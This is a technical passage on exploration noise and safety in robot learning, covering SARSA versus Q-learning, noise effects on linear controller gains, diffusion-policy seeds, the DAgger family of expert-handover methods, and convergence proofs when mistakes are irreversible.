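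A machine that will keep exploring in service should therefore learn on-policy, at the noise level it will have in service. For a machine that will stop exploring, SARSA's detour wastes time and Q-learning's path is the right one. Wheel slip and gusts of wind don't change this, because they affect the next state and both algorithms learn from that. But Q-learning finds the edge path by walking it with the noise on, and a physical machine would suffer those falls. (If ε shrinks to zero during training, SARSA can end up on the edge path as well.)

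Testing the Q-learning policy without noise can be misleading. The engineer will see no falls, but if the operator then turns learning back on in service with ε = 0.1, more than a fifth of crossings end in a fall, although the learned path is the same.

### Policies that learn to stay random

Some algorithms reward randomness directly. An entropy-regularised learner maximises the expected total of

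r(t) + λ·H(s(t))

where H is the entropy of the policy in that state, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and λ sets how much spread is worth. With a finite menu of actions, the best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). With the cliff values above and λ = 1, the machine would take the best move 79% of the time and move up or left about 11% of the time each. It would practically never step over, since exp(−103) is zero for any practical purpose. So this kind of randomness avoids mistakes that the learner already knows to be expensive, which epsilon-greedy choice doesn't. It gives no protection against the ones it has yet to discover.

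SAC belongs to this family. It counts as off-policy because it can learn from data collected under other policies, but its value estimates are for a controller that keeps sampling its actions. SAC also adjusts λ during training to hold the entropy near a target. *Fade to... Red?* set this target to minus the number of command dimensions. If the noise is roughly normal and equal in every dimension, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.09 on the scale from −1 to 1. The noise therefore never disappears by itself, so the engineer has to remove it.

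Developers usually deploy the centre of the policy's action distribution. López and Cruz tested their policies with a(t) = tanh(μ(s(t))), the SAC formula without its random term, and treated that as the policy a robot would use. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, say this is common practice because random controllers lack robustness, safety and traceability. An investigator can replay a deterministic policy on the recorded observations and get the same commands. Montenegro and colleagues prove that training with noise can converge to the best deterministic policy under certain conditions on the shape of the reward. They also show how to choose the training noise to balance how much data the learner needs against how well the noise-free policy performs.

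A machine can also learn a deterministic policy from the start. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) reports faster and more stable learning with this approach than with random policies in numerical experiments. Such learners usually still explore with added noise, but removing the noise leaves exactly the policy the algorithm was improving.

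### When the average of two good routes is a bad one

Deploying the average can fail badly if the policy has learned more than one good way to act. Suppose a cart approaches a pillar, and half of its training examples pass it 1 m to the left and half 1 m to the right. A controller trained by regression chooses the offset c that minimises the mean squared error:

½·(c − 1)² + ½·(c + 1)² = c² + 1

The minimum is at c = 0, where the pillar stands, so averaging examples that were all safe produces a collision. *MARS Policy* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of deterministic regression policies, which struggle when one observation allows several valid actions. SAC is less prone to this problem because a cart that drives into the pillar loses reward, so a single bell curve of commands will normally settle on one side of it.

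Sampling the action may not solve the problem either. If the cart chooses left or right with equal probability at every step, the movements largely cancel. With a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s and 30 draws a second, the cart is typically only 13 cm off its line after two seconds, and it hits any pillar much wider than that. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025) prove the general result in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning*: as the time between draws shrinks to zero, a machine that samples its actions comes to move according to the average of its dynamics over the policy. To avoid the pillar, the cart has to draw once and keep going that way until it has passed, which in this example would put it 1 m to one side.

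### Noise and the best gain of a linear controller

For one class of machines, it is possible to calculate exactly how noise changes the best policy. A linear-quadratic controller assumes that the next state is a linear function of the present state and the command, and it minimises a cost that grows with the square of each. In the simplest case the state is one number, such as the cart's distance from the middle of the aisle:

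s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t) + σ·n(t), with a cost of s² + a² at each step

The best policy is a = −k·s, where the gain k says how strongly the cart steers back. Let the expected future cost from state s be P·s² plus a constant. The controller then chooses a to minimise

a² + P·(s + a)² + P·σ²

The noise adds only the last term, which doesn't contain the command a, so it raises the cost but leaves the best command unchanged at k = P/(1 + P) = 0.62. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) states that the best gain with noise is also the best without it for machines with many state variables. An engineer can train such a controller with white noise of fixed size, switch the noise off, and keep the gain.

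The result fails if the noise grows with the command. If the motor delivers a·(1 + θ·n) instead of a, the last term becomes P·θ²·a². Larger commands now cause larger errors, so the best gain falls to P/(1 + P·(1 + θ²)), where P is somewhat higher than before. Noise that grows with the distance from the target raises the best gain, because returning quickly to the target reduces the noise.

| Noise during training | Best gain k |
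|---|---|
| None, or white noise of fixed size | 0.62 |
| Proportional to the command, θ = 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Proportional to the command, θ = 1 | 0.41 |
| Proportional to the state, half its size | 0.69 |
| Fixed size, correlation 0.9 between steps | about 1.5 |

The last row gives the gain with the lowest average cost over a long run near the target. The argument fails when the noise is correlated, because the cart's present position then helps predict the coming noise. If the cart is left of centre, noise has probably been pushing it left and will probably continue to, so a stronger correction works better. Hollenstein, Zaric and colleagues analysed coloured noise in this setting in *Pink Noise LQR*. For a given linear policy, the colour doesn't change the expected path, but it changes both the expected cost and the best policy. The effect is negligible far from the goal, where the starting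 error accounts for most of the cost, but matters close to it, where most of the cost comes from the noise.

A gain tuned to correlated noise can perform poorly once the noise is off. In the example, k = 1.5 makes the noise-free cart overshoot the centre at every step by half its previous distance from it, and the total cost of correcting an initial error is about 2.7 times that with k = 0.62. It is therefore worth checking a policy trained with red noise for overshoot once the noise is off, at least near its target. *Linear Quadratic Control with Non-Markovian and Non-Semimartingale Noise Models* (2025) describes an older remedy from control engineering, which is to filter coloured noise into white noise so that standard methods apply. A learner's software has access to the noise it adds and could cancel it exactly, but then the machine would not explore.

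Real machines have limits, contacts and edges, so the theorem is only a guide. It fails completely at the cliff, because the penalty jumps at the edge and even noise of fixed size changes the best path.

### Policies that sample by design

Many recent robot controllers have no noise-free version to deploy. Diffusion and flow-matching policies learn from demonstrations to turn random numbers into movements. In flow matching, the training program mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise w,

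a_τ = (1 − τ)·a + τ·w

and a network learns how to get from the mixture back to the action. On the robot, the program starts from pure noise (τ = 1) and refines it in steps into a chunk of commands that suits what the cameras show. Vision-language-action models often use the same method and take a written instruction as well.

The robot learns nothing from this noise, so it is not exploration. The noise selects among movements that the network has learned, and each chunk can be smooth, so it doesn't shake the motors as white noise does. In the pillar example, one draw would send the cart past on the left and another on the right, and a long enough chunk would commit it to the chosen side. This ability may explain less of these policies' success than people suppose. After comparisons on 28 imitation benchmarks, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, attribute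 most of the advantage over regression to a combination of added noise and supervised computation in several steps. *MARS Policy* keeps the variety only for moments when several actions are valid, and learns faster as a result.

A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same draws. If the refinement steps use the common deterministic form, the starting noise is the policy's only source of randomness, so the seed and the observations determine every command.

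### How much results vary from run to run

*Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) isolated the effect of the sampled noise. The researchers had GR00T-N1.5, a vision-language-action model, move objects from a cabinet to a counter in simulation. They ran the test ten times with the same scenes, so that only the policy's noise varied. With 50 trials per test, the success rate of one version of the model ranged from 12% to 28%. With 500 trials, it ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%. An earlier version, saved after 20 passes through the training data instead of 80, succeeded more often and varied less, from 34% to 42% with 50 trials and from 37% to 39.6% with 500.

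The researchers conclude that more trials cannot fully remove the randomness. But the spread they measured, 4.8 points, is no larger than chance would produce (50 independent trials at a 21% success rate have a standard deviation of 5.7 points), and it shrinks with more trials in the usual way. Their practical advice still holds, because many papers claim improvements of a few points from about 50 trials. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), for example, the measure of how several disturbances combine was −7.0 points for the model π0.5 and statistically significant, but only −3.0 when the test was repeated with fresh sampling.

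Fixing the seed does not guarantee the same test, either. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark, the same seed can produce different instructions for the same scene, and different arrangements of clutter depending on how many episodes have already run. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published model with its official seeds and got scores that differed by more than 27% on three tasks. The researchers suspect the simulator was the cause, because small changes in light and shadow may have altered what the policy did.

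On physical robots, conditions can also change between tests. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), one trained model on a low-cost arm succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but in only 2 of 10 when the researchers tested it again six days later. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would occur by chance in about 7% of such pairs of tests. The drop could be due to chance or to a change such as a loosened joint or different daylight, and ten attempts per test are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

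Variation between training runs is fixed before the robot starts work. For the model π0 with a fixed camera, *TAVIS* (2026) measured average success rates from 23.8% to 38.8% over three training runs that differed only in their seed. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) found much smaller differences, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.7 points across training seeds. An operator can test several trained policies and keep the best. Sampling noise, however, continues during operation, so a policy that passed its acceptance test may act differently in the same situation the next day.

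### Choosing the noise instead of drawing it

One way to remove that uncertainty is to choose the starting noise once and keep it. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, left trained policies unchanged and replaced the fresh draw of w at each decision with one constant vector. They tried a number of random vectors, scored each by its success rate, and tested the best on new episodes. It beat fresh noise in 46 of 51 tasks, most of them in simulation. On a real Franka arm the results were:

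| Task | Success with fresh noise | Success with the best fixed noise | Test episodes | Search episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 80% | 98% | 50 | 150 |
| Assembling a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 | 61 |
| Picking up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 | 50 |
| Pushing a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 | 50 |

The search for the block task took about half an hour. It also found a vector with which the arm succeeded only 2 times in 50. A sampling policy's average success rate can therefore hide some draws that almost always work and others that almost always fail.

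Searching over w reintroduces exploration, with noise that stays fixed for a whole episode. It is less risky than sending random motor commands because everything the robot tries comes from a network trained on sensible movements, but some risk remains. In a simulated task where an arm had to steer between obstacles, Patil and colleagues ran 300 fixed vectors, and a few produced a route that no demonstration had taken. They also note that a small change in w can lead to very different actions. On hardware, they scored only success or failure at the end of each episode, so the scores don't distinguish missing a block from hitting the table hard.

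Other methods choose the noise or the action each time. DSRL, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning to choose w based on the current observation. Patil and colleagues expect that a well-tuned version may do better than a constant vector, but in their tests DSRL did not improve on π0 when it had to choose all 1,600 numbers in that model's noise. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) leaves the noise random, draws several chunks of commands, and learns from the results of earlier runs which chunk to execute.

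Holding w constant makes the robot's behavior repeatable, which helps with testing and accident investigation, but the robot also repeats its mistakes. A policy that draws fresh noise and succeeds 80% of the time in a given scene will fail twice in a row only 4% of the time. With w fixed, a robot that misses the block and returns to the same position will see almost the same image and probably miss again.

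## Mixing the learner's actions with those of an expert

A robot that repeatedly misses a block in the same way probably learned from demonstrations that contained no misses. Data about what to do after a mistake can come from random noise, or from letting the partly trained robot act while an expert, either a person or a trusted controller, shows what it should have done and sometimes takes over. With an expert involved, much of the exploration comes from the learner's own errors. The risk depends on who has control at each moment and how control passes between them.

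### Why a copied policy drifts

In behavioural cloning, the simplest way to copy an expert, engineers record what the expert observes and does, then train a network to give the same action for the same observation. The training data therefore cover only states the expert visited. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists many reasons the copy will stray from these states, including too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, delayed commands and the demonstrator's own mistakes. A small error puts the machine in a slightly unfamiliar state, where the copy is less accurate, so the next error tends to be larger.

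*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a worst-case bound for a machine trained to copy an expert. If the copy chooses wrongly with probability e in the states the expert visits, it can make up to T²·e mistakes on average over T steps. Suppose a warehouse cart makes 30 decisions a second on a 30-second trip, so T = 900, and e is 0.001. The cart would average 0.9 mistakes per trip if its mistakes never led it to states the expert doesn't visit, but the worst-case bound is 810. The paper also cites a simple prediction problem in which an error makes every later answer wrong until a second error reverses it. With the same numbers, the formula for that problem gives 242 mistakes.

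More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and his co-authors had a person steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A learner trained to copy the person's steering kept falling off however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly alike and hardly ever showed the kart recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a learner that ended up pressed against one often stayed there.

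### DAgger: the learner acts and the expert labels

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert controls the machine, and the software trains a first learner on the recorded states and actions.
2. In the next round, the expert acts at each step with probability m, and the learner acts otherwise.
3. For every state the machine visits, the software records the action the expert would choose there, whoever was in control.
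4. The software adds these records to all the earlier ones and trains a new learner on the whole set.
5. The value of m falls, and the process repeats from step 2. At the end, the engineer keeps the learner that does best in validation.

Step 3 adds the missing examples of recovery. If the learner lets the cart drift towards a shelf, the new data include the steering command that would bring it back.

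In the kart game, the learner practised for 20 rounds of one lap each, and after 15 rounds it no longer fell off the track. An earlier method, which picks at random among several learned policies at each step, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues attribute these falls partly to the random choices. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,250 units long, the learner travelled 3,030 units on average when m halved every round and 2,980 when m dropped to zero after the first round. It improved much more slowly when m fell by only a tenth each round.

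The simplest version sets m = 0 from the second round, and according to the paper it often works best. On a real machine, it would give full control to a learner trained on only one round of data. The game resets the kart after a fall, so these experiments measured how fast the learner improved but not the damage that real falls would cause.

DAgger also demands a lot of work from a human expert. At 30 decisions a second, an hour of driving needs 108,000 labels. A person can supply them by moving a joystick as if steering, but the joystick has no effect on most steps because the learner is usually in control. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) notes that people steer badly without feedback from their own actions, which lowers the quality of the labels, and that the work soon exhausts them.

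### What the theorem bounds, and what it leaves out

The main guarantee for DAgger, leaving out constants that don't grow with the trip, is

cost of the best learner ≤ cost of the expert + u·T·e_N

where e_N is the average loss, over all the states visited in N rounds, of the single policy that would have matched the expert best. The loss measures disagreement with the expert. The factor u is the most that one departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to u·T.

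If the expert can always recover within a few steps, as after a wrong turn in an open aisle, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². But if the cart can drive off a loading dock, no expert can bring it back, and u can be as large as T. The bound is then no better than the one for plain copying, even though an operator most needs a guarantee when mistakes are irreversible.

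The theorem also does not limit the chance of an accident in any round. It guarantees only that at least one of the N learners has a low average loss over the states that it visits, and the machine has to run with all the others during training. Even if that learner disagrees with the expert on only one step in a thousand, it gives an average of 0.9 wrong commands per trip, and its average loss is the same whether they occur in an open aisle or at the edge of the dock.

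A good record during training can also mislead, because the expert was helping. The chance that the expert never acts during a trip is (1 − m)^T. With m = 0.01 and T = 900, this is about 0.01%, so practically every trip includes some expert driving. The proof bounds the difference between the mixture and the learner on its own, but this bound is informative only when m is below 1/T. If m = 0.8^i in round i, m first falls below 1/T in round 31.

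### Switching at each step, switching by episode, and averaging

Papers on DAgger often write the mixture as m·expert + (1 − m)·learner, which looks like a weighted average of two commands. Santana explains that it means a random switch between the two at each step, and Ross and colleagues treat it that way in their proof. *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) describes the original method as a weighted average. A programmer working from the formula alone could build either version. A third option is to draw at random once per episode, which leaves either the expert or the learner in control until the end.

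A learner's actions can be mixed with an expert's by averaging their commands, by switching between the two at every step, or by picking one at random for the whole episode. Suppose a cart is approaching a pillar that the expert would pass on the left and the learner on the right. Averaging or switching at every step can send the cart into the pillar, and so can a single policy that has learned both routes. Picking once per episode takes the cart past on one side.

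### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Rapid switching can also make a machine diverge when either controller alone would keep it steady. Take a machine whose state consists of two errors, x and y, which should both be zero. One step under each controller changes them as follows:

Expert: x becomes 0.5x + 2y, and y becomes 0.5y

Learner: x becomes 0.5x, and y becomes 2x + 0.5y

In matrix form these are [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so every error eventually decays to zero under either controller. If the expert starts with x = 0 and y = 1, x is 2 at the first and second steps and then shrinks, reaching 0.04 by the tenth.

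When a coin toss decides who acts at each step, the average state follows the matrix

[[0.5, 2m], [2(1 − m), 0.5]], with eigenvalues 0.5 ± 2√(m(1 − m))

The average grows whenever the larger eigenvalue exceeds 1, which happens for every m between 0.067 and 0.933. The expert turns an error in y into a larger one in x, and would then remove it if it stayed in control. But the learner takes over and turns the error in x into a larger one in y. With the schedule m = 0.8^i, the first 12 rounds are in the unstable range.

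| Round | m | Factor by which the average state grows per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| 12 | 0.069 | 1.01 |
| 13 | 0.055 | 0.96 |

At 30 steps a second, the growth in round 3 would multiply an error by about 190,000 in one second, so a real machine would hit its limits almost at once. The average error also understates the danger, because the mean *squared* error grows for every m between 0.019 and 0.981, which covers rounds 1 to 17. In rounds 13 to 17, the average settles towards zero while a few runs with an unlucky sequence of draws swing widely.

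Averaging the commands gives the same matrix if the machine responds linearly. It removes the randomness, so only rounds 1 to 12 are unstable, but in those rounds practically every run diverges even though the commands are smooth.

Switching by episode avoids the problem, because a single stable controller runs the whole episode and errors at most roughly double before they shrink. However, the learner then drives whole episodes by itself (one in five in round 1), and nobody corrects it if it is unstable on its own, as an early learner may well be. A compromise is to keep each chosen controller in charge for a minimum time. Five steps (a sixth of a second) are enough in this example, because every stretch of five or more steps under one controller ends with a smaller total error than it began with.

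The example is a calculation using two controllers chosen to conflict. A learner that already imitates the expert closely will not behave like this, so the risk is highest in the early rounds. For a linear machine, an engineer can calculate the eigenvalues for every planned value of m before the first run, but no such simple check exists when the learner is a neural network.

### SafeDAgger: predicting the distance from the expert

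The coin toss is also flawed because it doesn't depend on what the learner is about to do. If the learner proposes to steer into a wall, the machine still does so with probability 1 − m. Later methods replace the toss with a rule.

In Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger, a second network uses the learner's internal representation of the camera image to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If it predicts a larger difference, the expert drives. Only those moments need expert labels, which cuts the labelling work.

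Tests of SafeDAgger used the racing simulator TORCS at 30 decisions a second, with a rule-based program as the expert, seven training tracks and three test tracks. A learner trained only by copying the expert could not drive reliably alone. With a second network deciding when to hand control to the expert, it completed every test lap, and the expert drove 7.1% of the time on an empty road and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without the expert, while a learner trained by ordinary DAgger on the same number of examples improved more slowly.

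The rule measured only steering, so a learner that steered exactly like the expert but failed to brake for a stopped car would have counted as safe. The second network is itself learned and can be wrong, particularly on a road unlike those in its data. One fixed limit also cannot suit every place, because a steering difference of 0.05 matters little in the middle of an empty road but may be too much beside a wall.

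### EnsembleDAgger: measuring disagreement among learners

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) raised this objection to the fixed limit in *DropoutDAgger* and tested a rule that also considers the learner's uncertainty. Their software runs the network many times, each time with a different random part switched off, and lets the learner act only if enough of the resulting actions are close to the expert's. On a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, both the coin toss and the distance rule lowered the reward that expert and learner earned together, while the new rule kept it at the expert's level.

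A year later, the same researchers replaced the switched-off parts with several complete networks that start from different random values and train on the same data. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) let the learner act only if two conditions hold:

- the average of the networks' actions is close enough to the expert's action;
- the variance among the networks' actions is small enough.

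The variance condition guards against chance agreement between the learner and the expert. A learner whose output is wrong across a region may still match the expert's at a few points, just as two unrelated curves can cross. The distance between their actions is zero at those points, so the distance rule gives the learner control even though it has not learned how to act in that region. Networks trained from different starting values usually disagree there, which produces a high variance.

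They compared the two conditions separately on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks. A run failed if the pendulum left the region from which the expert could still bring it upright. In 30 repetitions of six rounds, the variance rule had no failures. The distance rule had some at both limits they tried, and the stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning. Zero failures in 180 runs is encouraging, but even if the runs were independent, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 1.7% per run. On HalfCheetah, combining the two conditions always protected the joint reward better than either alone, and at one setting the learner also did slightly better than with the variance rule alone.

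The main danger of using the variance rule alone is that the networks can agree on a wrong action, because they all learn from the same data. If none of the demonstrations included a glass door, for example, every network might mistake one for open floor and recommend full speed, and the variance would be close to zero. The distance condition would catch this error only if the expert supplied an action at that moment, so neither rule would stop the cart if a human expert responded only when the networks disagreed.

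The method also treats familiar states as safe. That is reasonable if the expert keeps well clear of danger, but Menda and colleagues point out that some tasks force the expert to pass close to it repeatedly. A cart that runs along the edge of a loading dock on every trip will have plenty of data from there, so the networks will agree and the learner will get control where a small error is most dangerous.

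### When a person decides to take over

A person can watch the machine and take over when something looks wrong, instead of the machine calculating a distance to decide when to hand over control. According to Kobayashi, HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, works this way. Menda and colleagues report that its developers also used it on real vehicles to set the limit on disagreement. The person gets real feedback because they are driving the vehicle when they make corrections, not steering a joystick that has no effect.

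Human experts can react too late to prevent an accident. Kobayashi argues that a delay does little harm when a robot handles stationary objects, which is mostly what researchers have used these methods for, but can be fatal when the machine is moving fast or balancing. A cart moving at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in the half second a person takes to respond. In the same time, the lean of a two-legged robot with its weight half a metre above its feet grows about ninefold. A lean that the controller could easily have corrected may have become a fall before the person touches the controls.

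An automatic rule that hands control to a person has the same problem in reverse, since the person may not be ready to take over. In one extra run, Zhang and Cho had the second network predict the learner's error one second ahead, and they report a trend similar to their main results. A second of warning should help, although a car at 50 miles an hour covers 22 m in that time. Their expert was a program that responds at once, so the run did not test whether a second is enough for a person to look up, understand the situation and steer.

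### CubeDAgger: one command from all the candidates

Kobayashi's own method, CubeDAgger, avoids handovers by combining commands from the learner and the expert at each step. It takes eleven candidates, ten from the learner's networks and one from the expert, and chooses the command with the smallest weighted distance to them. If the candidates follow a bell curve, the result is their mean, and if a few lie far from the rest, it moves towards the median. The expert's command gets more weight when it differs from the networks' commands. The method also trains the networks to keep their disagreement within a set limit, and adds red noise to the learner's commands.

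In three simulated tasks with 21 runs per condition, EnsembleDAgger with a loose distance limit (1.0) lost much of the expert's performance while collecting data. With a tight limit (0.1), it kept that performance, but its policies performed poorly under disturbances. CubeDAgger lost less performance than the loose version, and its policies were more robust to disturbances than those from either version.

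Kobayashi also tested a physical four-legged robot, which had to scoop up three balls with a net under its body. A person watched through the robot's camera and guided it with a six-way joystick, giving commands 30 times a second. Training lasted 30 one-minute episodes. With EnsembleDAgger, the learner took over early and made wrong movements. The person pushed the joystick harder to get control back, and when the rule finally returned control, the robot carried out the exaggerated command and hit a wall. With CubeDAgger and white noise, these sudden switches disappeared, but the camera picture shook so much that the person felt motion sickness. Kobayashi stopped both comparisons after one trial.

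The full method, with red noise, completed three trials, and the robot missed only two balls in all the training episodes. Working alone, the trained policies collected all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. In most of the failures, the last ball was hidden behind the net. One trial for each alternative isn't enough to compare success rates, but the collisions show how a handover can go wrong when the person doesn't know who is in control.

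CubeDAgger requires a command from the expert at every step, so the expert cannot rest even when the learner does well. Because it blends commands, it may also steer straight at an obstacle that the expert and the networks would pass on opposite sides. Giving the expert extra weight makes this less likely, but the experiments didn't include such a case. The weights also change from step to step, so the eigenvalue calculation for a fixed m cannot show whether the blend is stable.

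### TubeDAgger: staying near the expert's path

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses only the machine's state, not the learner's commands, to decide when the expert should take over. Before training, the software runs the expert many times and calculates a tube around its path. At each moment the tube is shaped like a stretched ball, which should contain the states the expert can reach. The expert takes over when the machine is too far from the centre, for example at 0.8 of the distance to the boundary, and gives control back only when the machine is well inside again, for example at 0.5.

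The gap between these limits keeps control from switching back and forth around a single threshold. The idea comes from LazyDAgger, an earlier method that applies two limits to SafeDAgger's predicted distance. The researchers compared the methods on simulated tasks by counting how many times control switched before the learner could do the task alone. They published two sets of counts, which differ considerably.

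| Simulated task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 242 or 172 | 220 or 235 | 187 or 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 536 or 316 | 109 or 66 | 84 or 31 |
| Pendulum | 1,426 or 94 | 284 or 155 | 32 or 0 |
| Double pendulum | 2,327 or 118 | 0 or 188 | 0 or 0 |

TubeDAgger had the fewest handovers, or tied for the fewest, in both sets, but disagreements this large make the size of its advantage uncertain. Fewer handovers did not always produce a better learner. On HalfCheetah, TubeDAgger's final reward was 9,135, compared with 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger. Lemmel and colleagues present the method as needing no tuning for each task, but in the same set of HalfCheetah tests, its median reward was below zero with limits of 1 and 0.9 and about 7,300 with limits of 0.8 and 0.5.

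The software has to know which part of the tube applies at each moment. If a cart waits ten seconds for a pedestrian, it is then compared with where the expert would have been ten seconds later, and may look far off course while standing safely in the aisle. If the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly all the driving and the method becomes plain copying, but if it is too wide, the learner gets too few corrections. The researchers also set the probability that the tube contains the expert's reachable states at only 80%. Because the rule is based on positions rather than commands, a learner can order a dangerous movement from the centre of the tube and keep control until the machine has left it.

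Like LazyDAgger, the method adds random noise to the expert's commands to make the recoveries in the data more varied. The expert is in control because the machine has strayed from its usual path, so the noise disturbs the recovery. An engineer using either method on a real machine could leave the noise out until the machine is back inside the tube, but the recoveries in the data would then be less varied.

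## Convergence proofs and mistakes that cannot be undone

The guarantee for DAgger is much less useful when a cart can drive off a loading dock, because no expert can bring it back. Proofs that a trial-and-error learner will eventually find the best policy have the same weakness, because they require the learner to keep trying every action and assume that it will always be able to try again.

### What the proofs require

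SARSA, the on-policy algorithm from the cliff example, learns about an action only by taking it. Any finite number of tries leaves some error due to chance, so the proof of convergence needs infinitely many. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual way to meet this requirement, which is a policy that is "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* credits the result to Singh, Jaakkola, Littman and Szepesvári (1998) and states two conditions:

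- the learner takes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often;
- in the limit, it takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1.

The size of each correction, α, must also shrink at a suitable rate. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024), for example, uses 1/(t + t₀), where t₀ is a constant. If the policy never changes, SARSA converges only to the value of that policy.

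A physical machine can meet the first condition and still stop learning about part of its environment. A cart that falls to the bottom of the dock and cannot get out can try every command infinitely often with its wheels in the air, but its estimates for the aisles stop improving when it falls. To find the best policy everywhere, the learner has to be able to return to every state. It can do so if the environment is ergodic, meaning that the machine can get from any state to any other.

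Some proofs state this assumption explicitly. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) assumes that some sequence of actions leads from any non-terminal state to any other. Infinite exploration follows from this assumption and a limit on how fast the policy becomes greedy. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) instead gets its infinite visits from exploring starts, a method that begins new episodes from every combination of state and action. On hardware, someone would have to repeatedly return the cart to the edge of the dock, moving at full speed.

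Real machines are ergodic only if people repair them. If staff can retrieve and repair a fallen cart, the fall is expensive but the learner can continue. An injury to a bystander cannot be undone in the same way. Even on a safe floor, a cart with finely graded sensors may never encounter exactly the same state twice. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that epsilon-greedy choice then fails the infinite-visit condition and loses its convergence guarantee.

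### How long an exploring machine survives

Suppose a machine explores with probability ε(t) at step t, and each exploratory action destroys it with probability q. The chance that it survives N steps is the product of 1 − q·ε(t) over steps 1 to N. The table uses q = 10%, which is far too high for most machines but makes the conflict easy to see.

| Exploration probability at step t | Expected exploratory actions in a million steps, without a breakdown | Chance of surviving a million steps | Chance of surviving for ever |
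|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√t | 2,000 | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/t | 14 | 24% | 0 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 2.6 | 77% | 77% |
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 84% | 84% |

At 30 steps a second, a million steps take a little over nine hours. With the 1/t schedule, the chance of surviving N steps falls slowly towards zero, roughly as N^(−0.1). With 1/t², the machine has an 84% chance of surviving forever, but only because it explores on average once or twice in its whole life. Because exploration ends after finitely many tries, the convergence proof no longer applies. *State-Separated SARSA* notes a similar gap for a policy that explores for a fixed period and then stops.

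No other schedule avoids the conflict. If the draws are independent, the machine keeps exploring for ever only when the sum of ε(t) over all steps is infinite, and it has a chance of surviving for ever only when the sum of q·ε(t) is finite. With a constant q, the second sum is a multiple of the first, so they are either both finite or both infinite.

Even a 1/t schedule can give too little exploration for the proof. If reaching some state takes two exploratory actions in a row, the chance of taking both around step t is about 1/t², so the machine will reach that state only finitely many times. Reaching it infinitely often would require a schedule like 1/√t, which is fatal almost at once in this example.

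The limit matters much less at the rate assumed earlier for the warehouse cart, one dangerous action in 100,000. Under the 1/t schedule, even if every dangerous action were fatal, the cart would have a 99.99% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance would not fall to one half until the number of steps had about 30,000 digits. But the cart would explore only 14 times in those million steps, which take nine hours, and would learn very little from them. In practice, the danger comes from the much heavier exploration that a machine needs in its first days and weeks.

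The calculation also assumes that q never falls. A learner could lower q by avoiding actions that look dangerous, but it would need some way to learn which actions are dangerous without trying them.

### Optimal in every possible world

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that no way of choosing exploratory actions can remove the conflict if the learner, which they call an "agent", has to succeed in every environment that a computer program could describe. Such an environment can be random, can change over time and need not return to any earlier state.

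Let V be the agent's expected future reward from its present position, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V* be the highest value any policy could achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

V* − V → 0 as time goes on

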